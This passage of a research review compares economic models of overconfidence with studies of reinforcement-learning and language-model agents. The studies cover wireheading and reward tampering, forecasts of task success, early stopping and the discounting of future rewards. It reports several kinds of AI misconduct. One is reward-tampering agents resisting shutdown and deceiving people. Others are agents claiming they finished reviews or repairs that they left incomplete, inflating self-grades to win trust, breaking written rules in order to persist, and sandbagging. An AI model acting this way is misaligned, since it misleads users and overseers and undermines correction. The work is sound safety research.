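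The agent may even need more accurate beliefs than before. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and take in information about the world. They also show that, in a special case where the environment can overwrite the agent's program, the best reward-seeking agent with a box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since it gets the maximum reward as long as its program remains intact. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI able to tamper with its reward would have reasons to stop people from switching it off, and to deceive them until it was able to stop them. Such an agent would benefit from knowing exactly how likely its plans were to fail.

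The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to self-deceivers, because they have to replace their observations and so can no longer see the world as it is. Ring and Orseau think these agents resemble human drug users more.

### Proposed repairs

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that the natural way to avoid wireheading is to calculate an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from what it observes. An agent that wants a clean room then gains nothing by feeding itself pictures of one if its model still represents the room as dirty. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent without one might try to dry its hair with a pistol, a simpler and more serious problem than wireheading.

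To keep the model accurate, however, the designer has to train it only to predict well and keep the utility from influencing it. If the agent could also choose its model to raise its utility, it would choose one in which the room was clean, and would then be in the same position as Brunnermeier and Parker's optimist.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises the theory of agents like AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. The original theory assumed a reward signal, but this paper defines the best behaviour for a broad class of utility functions over everything the agent has done and observed. Replacing the reward signal doesn't by itself prevent delusion, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had no reward signal and still used the delusion box.

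Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, have the agent evaluate each new piece of experience before learning from it. The method forecasts training with and without the experience, then scores both forecasts using a frozen copy of the agent's learned estimate of long-run reward. It accepts the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score. For example, if an agent discovered that covering a sensor produced a high reward, the frozen estimate should show that learning to cover sensors would make it worse at the job. Opryshko and colleagues report that the method reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards in a range of environments while the agents kept improving at the intended task.

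This resembles strategic ignorance, except that the weak-willed person avoids true information, while the agent refuses misleading rewards that would corrupt its aims. But the agent depends on its frozen estimate being right, and if that estimate was learned from a faulty reward, the agent may reject the experience that would correct it.

Africa and Ting recommend the simplest fix, which is to let models grade themselves but keep the grades out of the reward. This removed the extra inflation in their experiments. They doubt it will be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people trust or deploy them. Such a model would be using overconfidence to persuade someone else, which none of the three economic models covers.

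## Overconfidence in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program built around a model trained on huge amounts of text. It works on a task in steps, such as reading files, running code or searching the web, until it produces a final answer. Researchers can ask it how likely it is to succeed and compare its estimate with the result.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to forecast their success at 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its chances. Among Anthropic's Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but Meta's and OpenAI's models showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

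In a second experiment, the models were offered nine work contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model was able to do half of the jobs, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models could see their earlier offers, submissions and results. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Even after repeated failures, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the models chose badly for the same reason as Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer, who applies the right rule to a mistaken belief.

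The third experiment used 499 longer software repairs, and the models made a new forecast after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three later models on 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of each model forecast whether the working copy would succeed, once before the work, from the task description and existing code, and again afterwards, from the finished repair. In a variant, it had to look for bugs before giving its forecast. The last two columns of the table show what an agent would earn in the example task if it acted on the forecast made before the work, and what it would earn if its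 forecast were accurate.

| Model | True success rate | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs | Earnings with the forecast before | Earnings if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | −0.272 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | −0.032 | 0.036 |

Forecasts of success usually fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop did not help to identify failures. Three quarters of the way through, Claude was underconfident, with an average forecast of 17% and an actual success rate of 27%.

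Some later models overrate their own work, while others underrate it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then grade their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes claiming a score in the mid-90s when the actual score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

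Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 60–65% of the hidden tests and often graded themselves near 80, while Opus 5 passed about 97% and gave itself 86 on two nearly perfect runs. These results don't show that Opus 5 is a better judge of its work, because a model that always answered "about 85" would look overconfident until its work became very good, and underconfident after that. When one especially hard program went badly, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5. Moore and Healy found the same pattern in people, who overestimated their scores on hard tests and underestimated them on easy ones.

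Some forecasts may be little more than a default number. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model that succeeds at about 20% of household tasks in a simulated world put its chance of success at exactly 0.50 at the start of each of 64 tasks. That forecast was about 30 points too high and contained no information about the individual task.

Agents can be too certain as well as too optimistic. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) had agents design computer hardware and predict its performance with an uncertainty range. The true result fell inside the range in at most 22% of cases.

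### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of false confidence in which it does not benefit the model. Developers judge models mainly by tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so a model optimised for these tests will learn to guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use this scoring.

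They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The threshold t corresponds to the cost in the example task, because answering raises the expected score only if p is above t. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the 30% guess scores −0.4 on average. With 0.75, the penalty is 3 and the guess averages −1.8. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 here, but their formula gives 3.) With 0.9, the penalty is 9 and the guess averages −6.

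Today's tests set the threshold for answering at zero, as in the example task where trying has no downside. A person who correctly believes her chance is 0.3 should then try, just as someone certain of success should. The grading rule therefore explains why models answer so readily, but not why they forecast a 73% success rate when they succeed 35% of the time. A model could guess on every question and still report its chances accurately when asked.

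Something else must inflate the forecasts, and training on human preferences is one candidate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so the model gets more reward for sounding sure. That habit could carry over to its forecasts. A developer could test this by training copies of one model under different grading rules and comparing their forecasts on the same tasks, but none of these studies does so.

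### Claims about work that isn't finished

Software tests create the same incentive, since a doubtful repair may pass but an admission of failure never does. An agent that learns this may present unfinished work as finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, that were small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it misled the user by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for the best models to 96% for the worst.

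Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

When agents misreport their work, they mostly overstate their success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents built other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it studied as overstatements of success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the work to the wrong place, so the user's request was still open.

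An agent can make a false report without believing it. People in Bénabou and Tirole's model forget bad news, whereas these agents still had a record of which files they had opened. They may have failed to check it, or training may have taught them to write reports that graders like, in which case they were bluffing rather than deceiving themselves.

### Does confidence improve an agent's work?

A language model continues the text in its context, which may include its own forecasts, a list of its past failures or a description of it as an expert. If the text portrays a careless worker, careless work may be a likely continuation. An agent's true chance of success could therefore depend on what is written about it in its context, much as the lawyer's depends on the cases he remembers. This would be a real version of Compte and Postlewaite's mechanism, though nervousness would play no part in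 it.

Context affects how well a model performs. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated conversations in which the user's instructions were incomplete at first. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the full instructions at once, and models that took a wrong turn didn't recover. The experiment varied how much the user had explained, not what the model had reason to believe about its own ability, so it doesn't show that models do worse when they lose confidence, as a lawyer might when his first losses unnerve him. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lose ability. They report that a method based on this explanation recovers much of the lost performance.

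Barkan and colleagues showed their models failures, and some models responded by lowering their forecasts. Their results cover forecasts, contracts and profits, but not whether the failures made the next piece of code worse. A direct test would give copies of one agent the same task, change only what the context said about its ability or record, and grade the work. The test would need careful design because a history of failures also contains bad code that the model might imitate. None of the studies here runs this test with praise, invented failures or changes to any emotion-like state inside the model, so the performance explanation remains open.

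The forecasts in the table are poor evidence that overconfidence improves an agent's performance. With evenly spread costs, they would be the best beliefs in Compte and Postlewaite's model only if each point of confidence raised the chance of success by 0.50 to 0.78 points, compared with 0.3 in the lawyer example. The copy that made the forecasts also did none of the work, so its optimism couldn't have helped the copy that did.

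Even if encouragement works, a developer doesn't need a mistaken forecast to get the benefit. The lawyer has to choose his cases with the same rosy memory that calms him, but a developer can put encouraging words in the working agent's context and ask another copy, given the true record, whether to take the job.

### Why agents stop early

Agents often stop long before they have to. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of a set of shorter tasks but only 8.1% of the longest. In a typical failed attempt at the longest tasks, it left 96% of its allowance unused. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of 1,050 tasks, and in 746 of these failures it ended the run itself by submitting a final answer. On one task it stopped after 11 of 81 required pages, using 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool attempts.

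A weak-willed person might behave this way, planning to finish a job and then giving up, but the agent's software may also be responsible. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 frameworks for running agents and found that several end the run when the model writes a message without using a tool. In these frameworks, an agent that pauses to summarise its progress accidentally ends the job. *SkillHorizon* also reports substantially different results on the same tasks when the agent ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

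An agent may also stop because it thinks it has finished. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work on each task. When they asked for 16 times as long, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long. It adjusted much more on open-ended jobs, where there is always something left to improve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra usually worked for the requested time, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish early and spent some of the remaining time idle.

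If agents stop because they overrate what they have done, more confidence would make them stop sooner. Like Bénabou and Tirole's student, who doesn't study because he expects to pass without studying, an agent that expects its draft to pass has little reason to check it. A pessimistic agent would do more work. When Kaddour and colleagues told the forecasting copies to look for bugs, the copies took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, and their forecasts became more accurate.

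A better sign of present bias would be an agent that planned to work for longer than it did. GPT-5.5 appeared to do this in an early study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, where it predicted that it would work for 72 minutes on average and stopped after 17.5. But Opus 4.8 predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks and worked for 85 minutes on average. Neither model's forecasts varied much with the task, so they look more like a stock answer than a plan. Overestimating working time is also the reverse of the planning fallacy.

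### Money now or money later

Several researchers have asked language models the questions economists use to measure people's impatience. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and other sums after various delays. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward after a delay of d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its face value and k measures impatience. As models got larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted their choices better and an exponential curve fitted them worse.

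Hyperbolic discounting causes the same reversals as present bias. Suppose a person's discount rate, k, is 1 per month. She values $1,500 in a month at $750, so she takes $1,000 now instead. If both payments are a year further off, she values the $1,000 at about $77 and the $1,500 at about $107, so she prefers to wait. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests models for this reversal by offering the same pair of rewards at a near and a distant date. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the models it tested discounted future money more steeply than people do.

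These answers may only imitate human text. The model will never receive the money, and it has learned from the writing of many people who prefer to be paid now. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT's estimated discount rate was higher when the question was in a language that marks the future tense strongly (between 1.95 and 2.21) than in one that marks it weakly (between 1.72 and 1.95). A model that imitates different groups of writers could easily show such a difference, whereas a stable preference for early rewards shouldn't change with the grammar of the question.

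An agent's choices can reflect both imitation and preference, because a habit learned from text can still govern what the agent does. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looks for the source of such choices in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses situations that call for delayed gratification as a controlled test of whether agents keep to a commitment, rather than as a claim about psychology.

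Bénabou and Tirole's argument depends on whether an agent skips work that it would have chosen in advance. A researcher could ask an agent to choose between less work now and a better result later, estimate its β from the answers, and see whether a low β predicts early stopping. None of these studies links β to early stopping. The forecasts in the table would be ideal only if β were 0.50 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.22 for Gemini and 0.42 for Claude, all well below Cheung and colleagues' estimates for people. If a developer found that an agent was impatient, it could reward persistence in training or change the rule for ending a run, without changing the agent's beliefs.

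### What enjoying a forecast would require

Brunnermeier and Parker's explanation would apply only if an agent were better off while it expected to succeed, whatever happened afterwards, and its forecasts rose for that reason. Ordinary training gives no weight to anticipation. The forecasts in the table would be ideal only if that weight were 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.44 for Gemini and 0.37 for Claude.

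Asking the agent how it feels can't establish that it enjoys anything. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 12 models rated their confidence, effort, ability, self-esteem and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) on 38 kinds of task. Their ratings of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did, which makes the ratings useful to developers. But a model that had learned how people describe pleasant tasks could rate a task as highly pleasant without enjoying it.

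Researchers could test whether an agent's forecasts follow its interests by offering it the same job for $1 and for $100 and asking for its chance of success each time. None of these studies includes this test. A wishful thinker should give a higher chance for the $100 job. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because a model may infer that better-paid jobs are harder, or imitate wishful people in its training text.

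The closest evidence is on whether models favor their own repairs. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge repairs by themselves and by another model on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. If the models favored their own repairs, Gemini should have rated its own higher too. Instead, both gave higher ratings to GPT, which was the more successful model on the full set of tasks.

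### What a developer would gain

An employer can profit from a worker's overconfidence because the worker bears the effort. But with an agent, the developer or the customer pays for every wasted step. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, only the models that learned to turn down work made money. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) let models choose between solving a problem and passing it on, and found that they kept more problems than they could solve. Some kept nearly every problem.

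Developers want agents that persist with long tasks, but they can train or instruct an agent to persist without giving it a false belief. Persistence can itself be harmful. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a written rule. Making four models more persistent raised the share of runs in which they broke the rule from 29.2% to 58.3%. The share fell back to roughly its earlier level when a user asked for the reason behind each action, but not when the user was silent or trusting. An overconfident agent would presumably carry on in the same way, with less reason to stop and ask. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) argues instead for letting agents quit when a situation is too unclear or risky.

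Accurate forecasts also help a developer decide what to do with finished work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. At the end, confidence was higher for a successful attempt than for a failed one about 85% of the time. Halfway through, the figure was at most 60%, where 50% is chance. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was about a plan they later dropped. Li and colleagues found that restarting after a low final forecast worked better than stepping in halfway.

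Forecasts that are much too high on average can still be useful in this way if they are higher for successes than for failures. Kaddour and colleagues showed that a simple statistical correction, fitted to past results, reduced the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts and its results to about 1 percentage point. The correction didn't make the forecasts any better at picking out failures, and they were little better than chance at doing so. Compte and Postlewaite worried that a person who corrected his forecast would disturb the memory that calmed him, but a developer can correct an agent's forecast without showing the agent the corrected figure.

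Overconfidence may offer some protection against the misuse of agents, but the protection is weak. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that can foresee failure is more dangerous in a cyberattack, where a failed step may lead to detection. An agent that aimed for a low test score to hide its ability would also score lower than it intended if it overrated itself, and evaluators might notice. However, several models in the contract experiment became more selective after only a few failures, and anyone who keeps a record of an agent's results can correct its forecasts.
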